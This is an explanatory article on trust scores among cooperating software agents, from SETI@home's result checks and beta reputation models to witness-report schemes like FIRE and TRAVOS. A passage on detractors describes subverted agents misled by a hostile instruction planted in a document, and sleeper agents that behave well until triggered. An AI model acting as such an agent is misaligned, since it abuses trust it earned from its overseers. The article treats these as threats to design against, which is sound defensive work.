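# Trust-based responsibility allocation among cooperating software agents

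## What trust between software agents means and how it governs responsibility

Trust-based responsibility allocation divides work and authority among software agents, which are programs that pursue a goal with some independence from their users. Each agent, or a server acting for the group, keeps a record of how reliably the others have done their part. Agents with good records get more work and fewer checks, while those with bad records get less work and may eventually get none. Designers of online markets, file-sharing networks and shared computing projects worked out much of the method in the 1990s and 2000s. The problem has returned because agents built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now hand work to one another with little human review.

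SETI@home, a search for radio signals from other civilisations, is a simple real-world case. From 1999, the project sent telescope recordings to more than 100,000 home computers owned by volunteers. Each computer analysed its share and returned a list of possible signals. The project's server could not inspect these machines and had only their answers, some of which were wrong. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, attribute the errors to processors that ran too hot or too fast, bugs in particular versions of the program, and volunteers who hacked it to claim credit for work their machines had not done.

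At first the server gave every job to two computers and accepted the result only if their answers agreed to within 0.1 hertz for frequencies and 1% for signal power. It allowed these margins because different processors round their arithmetic differently. If the answers disagreed, the server sent the job to a third machine, and so on until two matched. This checking used half of the project's effective computing power, so the team changed the rule. A computer that returned several verified results in a row gradually became exempt from double-checking, though the server still occasionally sent it a duplicated job at random. A machine that failed a check lost its exemption until it had returned a new run of valid results. Under the new rule, checking used only a few percent of the computing power.

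*BOINC* (2019), a paper on the software platform that SETI@home and many other projects used, describes the record behind this rule as a count of consecutive validated jobs. The platform keeps a separate count for each pairing of a computer with a program version, because some machines are reliable on their main processor but unreliable on their graphics chip.

### The terms

Researchers call the SETI@home server the *trustor*, the agent that relies on another, and each home computer a *trustee*, the agent it relies on. In *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2013) point out that the same agent may be trustor in one exchange and trustee in the next.

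A *trust score* is a numerical estimate of how likely an agent is to do a given kind of task as expected. BOINC's count of good results is a crude trust score. A run of twenty does not translate directly into a probability, but it does distinguish proven machines from unproven ones. The count uses only *direct evidence*, meaning the outcomes of the trustor's own past dealings with the trustee. Where such dealings are rare, a trustor can also collect *witness reports*, which are other agents' accounts of their own dealings with the trustee, and combine many of them into a *reputation*. These reports can fill the gap quickly but may be false. *Responsibility* is what the trustee is then allowed to do or decide.

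Authors distinguish trust from reputation in different ways. In *Trust in multi-agent systems*, Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) reserve "trust" for what an agent learns from its own dealings and "reputation" for what it learns from others, and admit that they draw the line for convenience. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for agents that assign work to other agents, treats reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history and trust as private to the trustor and dependent on the task. This second distinction is useful in practice because an agent can have an excellent reputation and still fall short of what a particular trustor requires for a dangerous job.

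### Trust as a belief and as a decision

Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as the belief that another party "will do what it says it will", or will return a favour, even though it could gain by defecting. Defecting here means breaking that trust for gain, as when a seller takes the payment and ships poor goods.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, objected to definitions of trust that require the trustee to be tempted to cheat, because partners with a common goal and no conflict of interest still depend on one another and can fail. Their wider notion fits most of today's language-model agents better, since agents working for a single operator usually have the same assignment and go wrong through error or outside manipulation more often than through cheating. Tomašev and colleagues also leave temptation out of their definition, which is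 the strength of the trustor's belief that the trustee can carry out the task within its stated limits and as the trustor intended.

In Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, trust is the mental side of delegation and always concerns some goal of the trustor's. The trustor wants a result, believes that the trustee can and will produce it, and decides to leave the action to the trustee. The two most important beliefs concern *competence*, which is the trustee's ability to do the task, and *willingness*, which is its intention to do the task and has to last until the task is finished. The trustor can hold either belief to a greater or lesser degree, but must decide either to hand the task over or to keep it.

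They compute a degree of trust by multiplying the trustor's confidence that circumstances will allow the task, that the trustee is able to do it, and that the trustee will do it. If the circumstances are certain to allow the task, an agent rated 0.9 for ability and 0.5 for willingness scores 0.45, and so does an agent rated 0.5 for ability and 0.9 for willingness. A trustor that stores only the product will treat the two alike, although the less able agent might do well on an easier job, and the reluctant one needs a reason to cooperate or someone to monitor it.

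Castelfranchi and Falcone disagreed with the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that the concept of trust adds nothing to the ordinary analysis of risk. They grant that he would be right if trust were only a probability, but answer that a probability alone gives no guidance on which new facts should change it or what to do if it is too low. Training, for example, raises an agent's competence without changing its willingness, while a contract may do the reverse. Ramchurn and colleagues thought the account relied too heavily on human psychology and lacked the rational grounding of models that learn from outcomes, and they suggested using those models' measurements to form the beliefs. In practice, outcomes seldom reveal which belief to revise. For example, a server cannot tell whether a false result came from an overheated processor or a cheat. The distinction between competence and willingness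 has nevertheless returned in work on language-model agents. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) draws on it to argue that an agent's statements of confidence should be based on demonstrated performance at the task.

The decision to rely on another agent also depends on how much harm failure would do. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow that some losses are so large that the trustor should refuse the risk however small its probability. Short of that, too much trust gives work to incompetent agents and relaxes control over it, while too little wastes good partners and spends time on proofs, inspections and over-detailed instructions. SETI@home's practice of running every job twice was roughly this kind of checking. Under their rule, the trustor should stop gathering evidence when getting the next piece would take more resources than its value to the decision justifies.

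### The cycle from evidence to responsibility

Schemes of this kind run in a loop. The trustor observes the outcome of a task, updates the trustee's score, and allocates responsibility according to the new score. If the score has fallen too low, the trustor *isolates* the trustee, refusing it tasks, messages or cooperation. Yu and colleagues call the first half of the loop trust evaluation and the second half trust-aware decision-making. They found that researchers between 2002 and 2012 worked mostly on trust evaluation.

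*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) describes a recent version of the loop among language-model agents that negotiate with one another over repeated episodes. In one of its set-ups, every trust-keeping agent receives the full public transcript after each episode and computes five measures of how every other party behaved. One measure is how often a party voted no in rounds where a single changed vote would have saved the deal. The agent combines the measures, using the same weights for everyone, to revise a private score between 0 and 1 for each party.

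The loop depends on assumptions that Yu and colleagues list as common in the field's models, including that the trustor learns the effect of an interaction as soon as it ends, that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that past behaviour helps to predict future behaviour. SETI@home came close to meeting the first two, because a second computer could repeat any calculation. A research summary or a piece of legal advice has no comparable test, and a flaw in it may surface long after the trustor has raised the score and given the agent more important work. Tomašev and colleagues propose correcting the score retroactively in such cases, but this cannot undo decisions the trustor has already based on the old score.

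Allocation also affects what evidence the system collects about each agent. An isolated agent completes no tasks, so it has no new outcomes that could raise its score. An agent exempt from checks produces many results, but they don't show whether it is reliable because nobody compares them with anything. SETI@home duplicated some jobs at random to keep collecting evidence about the machines that the server trusted most.

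### Four forms of responsibility

A high score most often brings an agent more tasks. Yu and colleagues describe the intended effect over time, in which reliable agents get more work and benefit from it while untrustworthy ones drop out. A score can also determine an agent's permissions, meaning the data, tools and money it may use. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call *graduated authority*, these permissions widen as the score rises and narrow as it falls. A new agent might face compulsory oversight and a cap on the value of any transaction, while a highly trusted agent works with almost no intervention.

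Reliable SETI@home machines earned lighter checks. Lighter checks delay the discovery of an agent's bad work but, unlike a permission, don't change what the agent is able to do.

Finally, a trust score can set an agent's *weight in a joint decision*. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses trust scores to help settle disagreements between language-model agents that write to a common memory. A score changes only when an outside party has judged an outcome, and it never carries over between fields, so an agent with a strong record in programming starts at a neutral 0.5 the first time it acts on a medical question.

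The damage from a mistaken trust score depends on how the score is used. If a task goes to the wrong agent, the only loss may be that task. Giving the wrong agent a permission exposes everything the permission covers, and giving its vote too much weight lets one wrong answer override several right ones. A score that is good enough for assigning routine work may therefore be far too weak a basis for the other three uses.

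### Open systems, closed systems and unreliable agents

An *open* system lets strangers join and leave as they like, while a *closed* system has a single operator who admits and controls the participants. Ramchurn and colleagues explain that openness is hard because the agents belong to different owners with their own aims. An agent can also sell poor goods, leave once it has the money, and return under a new identity with a clean record, a trick known as *whitewashing*.

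Designers can reduce, but not remove, the need for trust scores by setting rules under which agents gain nothing by lying. In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids and the winner pays only the second-highest bid, so no bidder gains by misstating what the goods are worth to it. The auctioneer, however, can still lie about the second-highest bid.

The distinction between open and closed systems is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Kantert, Klejnowski and colleagues, in *A Threatmodel for Trust-based Systems Consisting of Open, Heterogeneous and Distributed Agents*, count any computing grid run through central servers as closed, because the servers control who takes part. By that definition SETI@home was closed, although its volunteers were strangers and some of them cheated. Central control makes it easy to keep records, but it doesn't make the participants honest. *The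 Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), which covers a sister project on the same platform, states the working assumption that everything outside the project's own servers is unreliable, possibly deliberately. That project accepted a result only when machines belonging to at least two different volunteers agreed on it.

Many groups of language-model agents are closed in the stricter sense that one company chose every member. These agents don't have to deal with strangers, but their partners can still make errors. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that after one partner fails, some models also start re-checking the work of their other partners, so one unreliable component adds checking work across the system. It recommends that operators measure such behavior before deployment.

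A *detractor* is an agent whose participation lowers the group's results, and the remedy depends on the type of detractor. A *faulty* agent fails because of bad hardware, bad code or lack of skill, and its operator can repair it or give it other work. A *selfish* agent takes more than it contributes, like Kantert and colleagues' freerider, which submits its own jobs to the grid but declines everyone else's. Selfish agents may reform if selfishness no longer benefits them. In simulations by Wu and Sun, which Ramchurn and colleagues recount, sellers learned to exploit buyers that always cooperated. The buyers then learned to cheat back whenever a seller cheated, and the sellers returned to cooperating because it earned them more.

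A *malicious* agent's goal is to cause damage, so the prospect of losing future work does little to deter it, and the main defence is to isolate it. Kantert and colleagues list false results, floods of messages and unjustified bad ratings among its methods. The motive may not be clear from a single act, though. Kantert and colleagues class false results as sabotage, but the SETI@home volunteers who faked work wanted credit.

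A *subverted* agent is one that others trust but that now serves an attacker or a harmful aim. Its good record may be genuine. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an agent that still holds valid credentials while an outsider tricks it into misusing them. If the agent uses a language model, a hostile instruction planted in a document it reads can be enough. The agent's trust score reflects its behaviour before the takeover, so it keeps the responsibility it earned until bad outcomes lower the score. A *sleeper agent* reaches the same position by design, behaving well until a trigger or an opportunity appears.

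### Where the idea came from

Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), presented an early formal model of trust that a programmer could build into an artificial agent. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016) describes the model's scale as running from −1, total distrust, up to but not including 1. Zero meant that the trustor knew too little or did not care, which Marsh distinguished from distrust. He excluded 1 because an agent with blind trust has stopped reasoning about the situation.

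Online markets then applied the idea to millions of people. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser examined eBay data from 1999 and found that buyers and sellers left feedback more than half the time and that it was almost always positive. A trader's record still helped to predict later performance, although eBay's summary figure was far from the best predictor available. File-sharing networks had no central company to keep records, so researchers developed methods such as EigenTrust, which compute reputations from participants' ratings of one another.

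Developers of language-model systems are now using this older work. *MiniRep* (2026), a method for combining the answers of debating models according to their reputations, cites EigenTrust and other reputation models of that period. Open platforms now offer agents that differ in their underlying model, their tools and the program around them. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) objects that the usual single score per agent, borrowed from markets and file-sharing, assumes an agent is equally good at everything. It examines scoring each agent separately for each skill, but cautions that separate scores are not necessarily better.

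## Scoring an agent from its own record

SETI@home's count of consecutive valid results did not estimate the probability that the next result would be right. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) offered a simple way to calculate such a probability from a record. They designed it for online markets, where a central server collects traders' ratings of one another, but the same arithmetic works for a single trustor that uses only its own direct evidence.

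### The beta model

Suppose an agent succeeds at each task with a fixed probability p that the trustor does not know. Before seeing any results, the trustor gives equal weight to every value of p from 0 to 1, which is called a uniform prior. It then multiplies the weight on each value by p after each success and by 1 − p after each failure, because these are the probabilities of the two outcomes. After s successes and f failures, the weight on each value is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. Curves of this shape are beta distributions, which give the model its name.

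The trust score is the average of p under this curve. To find it, divide the integral of p × pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ by the integral of pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ, integrating from 0 to 1 in both cases. The integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ over that range equals a!b!/(a + b + 1)!, so most terms cancel and leave:

score = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

Wang and Singh (2010), in *Evidence-Based Trust*, trace the two added terms to Laplace's rule of succession. In effect, the uniform prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. An agent with no history scores 0.5, then moves to 0.67 if its first real outcome is a success or 0.33 if it is a failure. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad give a score of 8/10, or 0.8. The imaginary outcomes affect the score less as real ones accumulate.

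Some systems don't add imaginary successes and failures to an agent's record. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* divides successes by total tasks and uses 0.5 only for an agent with no record, so a single success lifts the raw score from 0.5 to 1. A designer can also choose a different prior. For example, one imaginary success and four imaginary failures would start every newcomer at 0.2, so it would need more successes to reach the same score.

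An outcome can be partly a success and partly a failure. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, a half-satisfactory job adds 0.5 to each count, and a valuable transaction can add more than a trivial one. Weighting by value makes it harder for an agent to earn a high score on low-value jobs and then exploit it on a high-value one. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales first.

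The model also assumes tasks are independent, but they often aren't. Twenty successes on nearly identical jobs reveal less about an agent than twenty on varied ones, but the formula gives the same score for both.

### How much evidence lies behind a score

If agent A has succeeded at 18 of 20 tasks and newcomer B has succeeded at all three of its tasks, A scores 19/22, or 0.86, and B scores 4/5, or 0.80. The scores are close, but B's record could easily be luck. An agent that succeeds only half the time has a one in eight chance of getting three out of three tasks right, but only about a one in 5,000 chance of getting 18 or more right out of 20.

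A cautious trustor can use the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the average. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains the values of p that are reasonably compatible with the record. If the true probability is p, the success rate x that a trustor observes over n tasks will typically differ from p by about the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The 95% interval keeps every p for which the gap between x and p is no more than 1.96 times that amount. Its lower bound is therefore the smaller solution of:

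(x − p)² = 3.84 × p(1 − p)/n

For B, x is 1 and n is 3, so the equation reduces to 1 − p = 1.28p and the lower bound is 0.44. For A, the lower bound is 0.70. The gap between the two agents is now 0.26, up from 0.06 on the plain score.

The interval in most introductory textbooks uses the observed rate x in place of p on the right-hand side. For B the right-hand side is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 1, which would mean that three successes prove the agent perfect. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the textbook interval is unreliable even for less extreme records. With a true probability of 0.5, an interval that should contain the right value 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time for 12 trials and 92% for 40. With a true probability of 0.005, the figure fell from 94.5% to 79.2% when the number of trials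 rose from 591 to 592. They recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer, and many agents' records are that small.

The shared-memory system uses the Wilson lower bound for high-stakes decisions. This bound gives new agents low scores. For an agent that has never failed, it equals n/(n + 3.84) after n successes, which is 0.21 after one success and first passes 0.5 after four. B would need six straight successes to overtake A on the plain score and nine to do so on the lower bound. That delay is reasonable before granting a dangerous permission, but for routine work it may keep a good new agent from getting the tasks it needs to prove itself.

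Wang and Singh record the amount of evidence as a separate number called *certainty*. They compare the curve for p with the flat line that represents knowing nothing. Each outcome shifts weight from some values of p to others, and certainty is the area under the curve and above the flat line. It is 0 with no evidence and approaches 1 as the curve narrows to a spike. For B, the curve is 4p³, which rises above the line at p = 0.63, and certainty is 0.47.

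| Record | Beta score | Wilson lower bound | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 18 of 20 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| B: 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Certainty depends on both the number of outcomes and their consistency. Four successes in four tasks give 0.54, but two successes and two failures give only 0.29. Wang and Singh criticise Jøsang's earlier measure for ignoring such conflict, since it gives 0.80 for any four outcomes. A mediocre agent can still have high certainty. The agent that succeeded at 50 of 100 tasks has about the same certainty as A because the trustor knows its success rate fairly precisely. A trustor that uses certainty must therefore consider the score too, while the Wilson bound combines the two in one number.

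### Letting old evidence fade

In the model so far, an agent's reliability never changes. In practice, its operator may replace the underlying language model, a tool it depends on may break, or an attacker may take over the agent. If every outcome keeps its full weight, a long record hides the change. An agent with 200 successes and no failures has to fail 200 times before its score returns to 0.5.

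Jøsang and Ismail multiply the counts of past successes and failures by a *forgetting factor* λ, a number between 0 and 1, before adding each new outcome. A factor of 1 keeps every outcome at full weight, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest. At 0.9, an outcome counts for 0.81 after two more tasks and about 0.35 after ten. In an unbroken run of successes, the success count is 1 + λ + λ² and so on, which never exceeds 1/(1 − λ), or 10 when λ is 0.9. With that factor, however long the good record, seven failures in a row bring the score below 0.5.

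The same limit caps the score at (2 − λ)/(3 − 2λ), even for an agent that never fails. The cap is 0.92 when λ is 0.9 and 0.67 when λ is 0. A designer who sets λ to 0.9 and then requires a score of 0.95 for some permission excludes every agent, probably unintentionally. Reaching 0.95 requires evidence equivalent to more than eighteen successes, which is possible only if λ is above 0.944.

*A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) describes the choice of forgetting factor as a trade-off between accuracy and evidence. In the paper's simulations, fast forgetting gave better predictions when an agent's behaviour drifted gradually or turned bad halfway through, but it left the trustor with little evidence and so with low certainty. For an agent that alternated between two good steps and two bad ones, every method tested had an average error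 close to 0.5, no better than always guessing 0.5.

They propose letting the trustor adjust the factor. The trustor treats its own past record like an adviser's forecast about the agent. It gives history more weight if the next batch of outcomes matches the forecast, and less if it doesn't. They tested this on the ratings of five Amazon sellers, who had between 60 and 452 ratings each, by predicting every rating from the earlier ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.34, compared with 0.35 for the best fixed factor, which was 0.82. Both errors amount to roughly 1.4 stars on Amazon's five-star scale, and the gain is negligible. The method is still useful because it did as well as the best fixed factor without anyone having to find that factor first.

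### Making failures count for more

In the basic model, one failure cancels one success. A designer may want the score to fall faster than it rises when a failure does far more harm than a success does good. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of language-model agents by giving each failure the weight of w successes, where w is called the *failure penalty*.

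Under their rule, the trustor keeps two running totals, a for good evidence and b for bad. After each task it multiplies both by the forgetting factor λ, then adds 1 to a if the task succeeded or w to b if it failed. The score is a/(a + b), which leaves out the imaginary outcomes used in the original beta model.

For an agent whose true reliability is a constant r, it is possible to work out where the score will settle. An average task adds r to the good total, because the agent succeeds with probability r. It also adds w(1 − r) to the bad total. Meanwhile forgetting removes a share 1 − λ of each total. The good total stops growing when the loss equals the gain:

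(1 − λ)a = r, so a = r/(1 − λ)

By the same reasoning, b settles at w(1 − r)/(1 − λ). The term 1 − λ cancels when the two go into a/(a + b), and the long-run score is:

r/(r + w(1 − r))

If failures count three times as much as successes (w = 3), an agent that succeeds 90% of the time (r = 0.9) settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. One that succeeds 30% of the time settles at about 0.13. In simulations by Nipu and colleagues, scores settled within 0.007 of the formula's value on average. The researchers feed each agent's current scores into a controller that grants and withdraws permissions. They note that DynaTrust, a defence against sleeper agents, also gives failures extra weight.

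With any penalty above 1, the score is no longer an estimate of the probability of success. The penalty divides the odds of success by w, so with w = 3, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. A threshold of 0.9 then excludes every agent whose long-run reliability is below 96.4%, which may be stricter than the designer intended. The penalty does not change the order of agents in the long run, since a higher r always gives a higher score.

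The forgetting factor determines how far the score swings around its long-run value, but does not change that value. For the agent with r = 0.9 and a score of 0.75, one ordinary failure lowers the score to 0.59 if the factor is 0.9, but only to 0.73 if the factor is 0.99. With the lower factor, a threshold of 0.6 would therefore cut the agent off after a single ordinary failure, which it has once in every ten tasks.

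A single penalty also treats all failures as equally serious. *SGTO-MAS* (Jamshidi, 2026), which picks a small team of language-model agents for each query, sets separate penalties for inventing facts, using tools unsafely, leaking data and obeying malicious instructions. After each task, it subtracts the total penalty from a mark for following the rules, then blends the result with the agent's previous score. This average doesn't record how many tasks the agent has done, so *SGTO-MAS* multiplies it by 1 − e^(−n/c), where n is the number of tasks and c is a constant the designer chooses. An agent that has done c tasks keeps 63% of its score, and one that has done 3c keeps 95%. New agents therefore start near 0, whereas the beta model starts them at 0.5.

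### Idle agents and different kinds of work

A forgetting factor discounts old outcomes only when a new one arrives, so an agent that was reliable in January and has done nothing since keeps its January score, even though its model and tools may have changed. Applying the factor every day instead of every task doesn't help in Nipu and colleagues' formula, because shrinking a and b by the same proportion leaves a/(a + b) unchanged. It does help in the original beta model, where the imaginary success and failure don't shrink, so the score gradually moves back toward 0.5.

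The shared-memory system handles idleness separately by halving a score's distance from 0.5 every 30 days. An idle agent at 0.9 falls to 0.7 after a month and 0.6 after two, while one at 0.1 rises to 0.3 after a month. This gives a repaired agent another chance, but it also lets a bad agent improve its score by waiting.

An agent's record at one kind of work may also be a poor guide to how well it does another, so BOINC and the shared-memory system keep separate records for different kinds of work. The shared-memory system's designers add that if scores never carry over, an attacker who earns trust in an easy field cannot use it to override a specialist in a sensitive one.

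Dividing a record by kind of task leaves less evidence for each score. Suppose A's 20 tasks were five each of four kinds, and both failures came in the same kind. Its lower bound for all the work together is 0.70. Scored separately, A gets 0.57 for each of the three kinds in which it never failed and 0.23 for the fourth. The separate scores show a weakness that the single score did not, but they also rate A lower on work it has always done well. With fifty kinds of task instead of four, most scores would be based on very little evidence.

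There is some evidence that separate scores are worth keeping. On an artificial test of conflicting claims, the shared-memory system learned how reliable each source was on each question. It settled 58% of the conflicts, and in 12.7% of those decisions it chose a wrong value when the right one was available. With every trust score fixed at 0.5, it settled only 33% and made this error in 15.5% of its decisions. Trust mattered less on real rumours from Twitter, where removing it changed about 10% of decisions, while removing the evidence behind the claims changed 30%. The artificial sources had stable differences in reliability that a score could capture, and real sources may not.

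### Where the verdict comes from

Every formula above assumes that someone has already judged each task a success or a failure. These judgments are best when a machine can check the result, for example by repeating a calculation, running a program's tests or verifying a proof. Even these checks can be wrong. A program may pass all its tests and still contain a security hole that no test covers, so its author's score rises when it should fall. A check can also be too strict. SETI@home would have marked honest volunteers' results as failures if it had not allowed for rounding differences.

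When a system can't check agents' answers directly, it can compare them and count agreement with the majority as success. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) tests this in simulations of vehicles and roadside sensors that share what they observe. When reports conflict, a central broker groups similar ones together and takes the largest group as the truth. It then lowers its trust in any agent whose report is too far from that group's. The method assumes that most agents near any place are honest. In case they aren't, the broker can keep a few hidden observers, which are trusted agents that watch but do not normally send reports.

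In one simulation, two cars conspired to discredit a correct roadside sensor without knowing that a third car was approaching. The plot succeeded in 5.7% to 11.7% of runs, depending on how much disagreement the broker tolerated. The broker identified both conspirators in about 70% of runs.

Müller and colleagues also simulated the traffic of Cologne with 10% of agents misbehaving. With one setting, a single comparison correctly flagged a misbehaving agent about 45% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest one about 10% of the time. Because one such verdict is too weak to act on alone, they calculated the effect of excluding an agent only after three adverse verdicts in one batch of three reports. An honest agent has a 0.1% chance of this in any batch (0.1 cubed), and a misbehaving agent about 9%. After 15 batches, or 45 reports, the system would have removed 76.1% of misbehaving agents and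 1.49% of honest ones.

The calculation shows how repetition can make a poor test useful, but it assumes that false accusations are independent of one another. If only one sensor can see a hidden car, it will disagree with the majority in every report, and the system will exclude it even though it is right. False exclusions also accumulate, and by the same formula the system would have lost 14% of honest agents after 450 reports unless it had some way to readmit them.

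Agreement between agents is good evidence that an answer is right when wrong answers are unlikely to coincide. Two faulty home computers, for example, would rarely produce the same false radio signal by chance. Agreement is weaker evidence among language models, which often make the same mistakes. Jamshidi's system nevertheless favours answers that are similar to the other agents' answers. It partly compensates by penalising teams whose members are too alike and agree too much.

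A third source of verdicts is another language model acting as judge. It can grade work that has no single right answer, such as a summary or a plan, and needs no majority. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* lists weaknesses that earlier researchers found in such judges. The judges tend to favour longer answers and answers in certain positions, and their verdicts can change with the order of the prompt. They may also rely on how confident an answer sounds, which the agent that wrote it can exaggerate. For these reasons, the paper's system keeps language models out of its decisions, ignores how confident agents say they are, and takes its verdicts from an outside party. The scores can still be wrong, because the outside party's mistakes go straight into them.

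The effect of mistaken verdicts is easy to calculate. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a share m of good work and wrongly passes a share k of bad work. An agent of true reliability r will then appear to succeed at the rate:

r(1 − m) + (1 − r)k

If the judge's error rates are both 10%, an agent with r = 0.9 appears to succeed 82% of the time. A failure penalty magnifies this error, and with w = 3 the agent's long-run score drops from 0.75 to 0.60. If the judge wrongly fails one result in ten from a flawless agent, that agent's score settles at 0.75. A perfect judge would give the same long-run score to an agent that really fails one task in ten.

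Collecting more outcomes does not correct this. The Wilson interval and Wang and Singh's certainty allow for luck in a small sample, but not for a biased judge. As the record grows, the trustor becomes more certain of the wrong number. An operator can correct for the judge's errors by having people check a sample of its verdicts, estimating m and k from it, and solving the equation for r. In the example, (0.82 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.1) gives the true value of 0.9.

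The correction fails if the judge makes different errors about different agents, as a judge that prefers long answers will. Suppose one agent is right 85% of the time but writes so briefly that the judge marks a tenth of its correct answers wrong. Another is right 80% of the time but writes such long answers that the judge marks a quarter of its wrong ones correct. The first appears to succeed 76.5% of the time and the second 85%, so the trustor ranks the worse agent higher. To detect this, the operator has to check a sample of each agent's work separately, which takes more human effort as the number of agents grows.

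## Using other agents' reports and resisting false ones

A trustor that has never dealt with an agent has no direct evidence about it. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 possible pairs, so most agents that meet will be strangers, even if each has a long history with others. Witness reports let agents share those histories. Ten witnesses that have each seen a trustee do four tasks can report 40 outcomes, so the trustor avoids 40 risky dealings of its own. But the trustor must also decide how far to trust the witnesses, some of which may gain by misleading it.

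### FIRE: four sources of evidence

*An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents FIRE, a model that uses four kinds of evidence because any one kind may be missing in an open system. *Interaction trust* is the trustor's direct evidence. *Witness reputation* comes from reports that the trustor collects from others. *Role-based trust* comes from rules written by the trustor's owner, for example that agents with the same owner are honest with one another, or that an ordinary seller tends to deliver slightly less than it promised. *Certified reputation* consists of signed references from past partners, which the trustee stores and shows to newcomers.

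The trustor finds witnesses by asking a few acquaintances. Those that have dealt with the trustee send their ratings, and the rest name acquaintances of their own that may know more. The trustor limits the length of these chains of referrals because searching takes time and distant witnesses tend to be less relevant.

Ratings in FIRE run from −1 to 1. For each source, the model averages the ratings, giving recent ones more weight. It also calculates a reliability between 0 and 1, which is higher when there are many recent ratings and lower when they disagree. The overall score is an average of the four results in which each source has the weight:

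weight = importance × reliability

The designer sets the importance of each source. Suppose it is 2 for direct evidence, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references, and no rule applies. A trustor's few disappointing dealings with an agent give a score of 0.2 with reliability 0.3. Witnesses give 0.6 with reliability 0.8, and the agent's references give 0.9 with reliability 0.9. Multiplying importance by reliability gives weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.45, and the weighted average is 0.54. If further dealings confirm the 0.2 and raise its reliability to 0.9, the overall score falls to 0.41. Other agents' reports therefore lose influence as the trustor gains experience.

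An agent chooses which references to show, so it will show its best. Huynh and colleagues accept that certified reputation probably overstates how well an agent will perform, but value it because it is available almost immediately. In their simulation, 100 agents provided a service to 500 others. Agents that relied on direct evidence needed more than 100 interactions to choose providers reasonably well, and even then they did worse than agents that used references did after only five interactions.

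These results come from a simulation in which every witness and referee told the truth. The designers assumed this to test whether the four sources were useful at all, and acknowledged that it was unrealistic for an open system. A thesis on the same model, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, adds a measure of each reporter's credibility to handle inaccurate reports.

### TRAVOS: discounting witnesses that proved wrong

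A witness can lie through *false praise*, which raises an agent's score above what it deserves, or *false blame*, which lowers the score below that. In *TRAVOS*, Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) expect praise from a witness that cooperates with the trustee and blame from one that competes with it. An honest witness can also mislead if the trustee gives the witness better service than it gives the trustor.

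One defence is to discard reports that differ sharply from the rest, but this works only if most witnesses are accurate. Teacy and colleagues describe a case in which no honest agent has ever dealt with the trustee, so the only agents with anything to report are those with a reason to lie. Their model, TRAVOS, instead assesses each witness by what happened after its earlier reports.

TRAVOS scores agents with the beta model. The trustor asks for reports only when its own evidence leaves it too uncertain. Because it does not trust every witness completely, it first estimates the probability ρ that a report is accurate, rather than simply adding the witness's counts to its own.

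Suppose a witness reports 60 successes and 20 failures, which give a score of 0.74. TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ranges, five in the paper's illustration, so this report falls between 0.6 and 0.8. The trustor looks up every time the witness gave a report in that range, about any agent, and the trustor then dealt with that agent. It draws a new beta curve from the successes and failures in those dealings. The share of the area under that curve between 0.6 and 0.8 is ρ.

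The trustor then pulls the report towards the flat curve that represents knowing nothing, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289:

adjusted mean = 0.5 + ρ × (reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted deviation = 0.289 + ρ × (reported deviation − 0.289)

Finally, it converts the adjusted curve back into successes and failures and adds them to its own counts. The table shows how much the report of 80 outcomes would count after different experiences with the witness.

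| Trustor's dealings after similar reports | ρ | Outcomes the report counts for |
|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 70 succeeded | 0.97 | about 60 |
| 10, of which 7 succeeded | 0.54 | 6.3 |
| None | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 10, of which 2 succeeded | 0.006 | 0.03 |

The discount is steep because adjusting the standard deviation shrinks large counts much more than small ones. Without the discount, a liar could outweigh everyone else by claiming thousands of dealings.

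Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers and 20 witnesses. Liars reported the opposite of what they had seen, which made a provider that was reliable 90% of the time look reliable only 10% of the time. In markets with liars, TRAVOS was at least as accurate as a method that discards unusual reports, and it improved as the trustor learned about each witness. When every witness lied, both methods were less accurate than ignoring the reports and scoring every provider 0.5.

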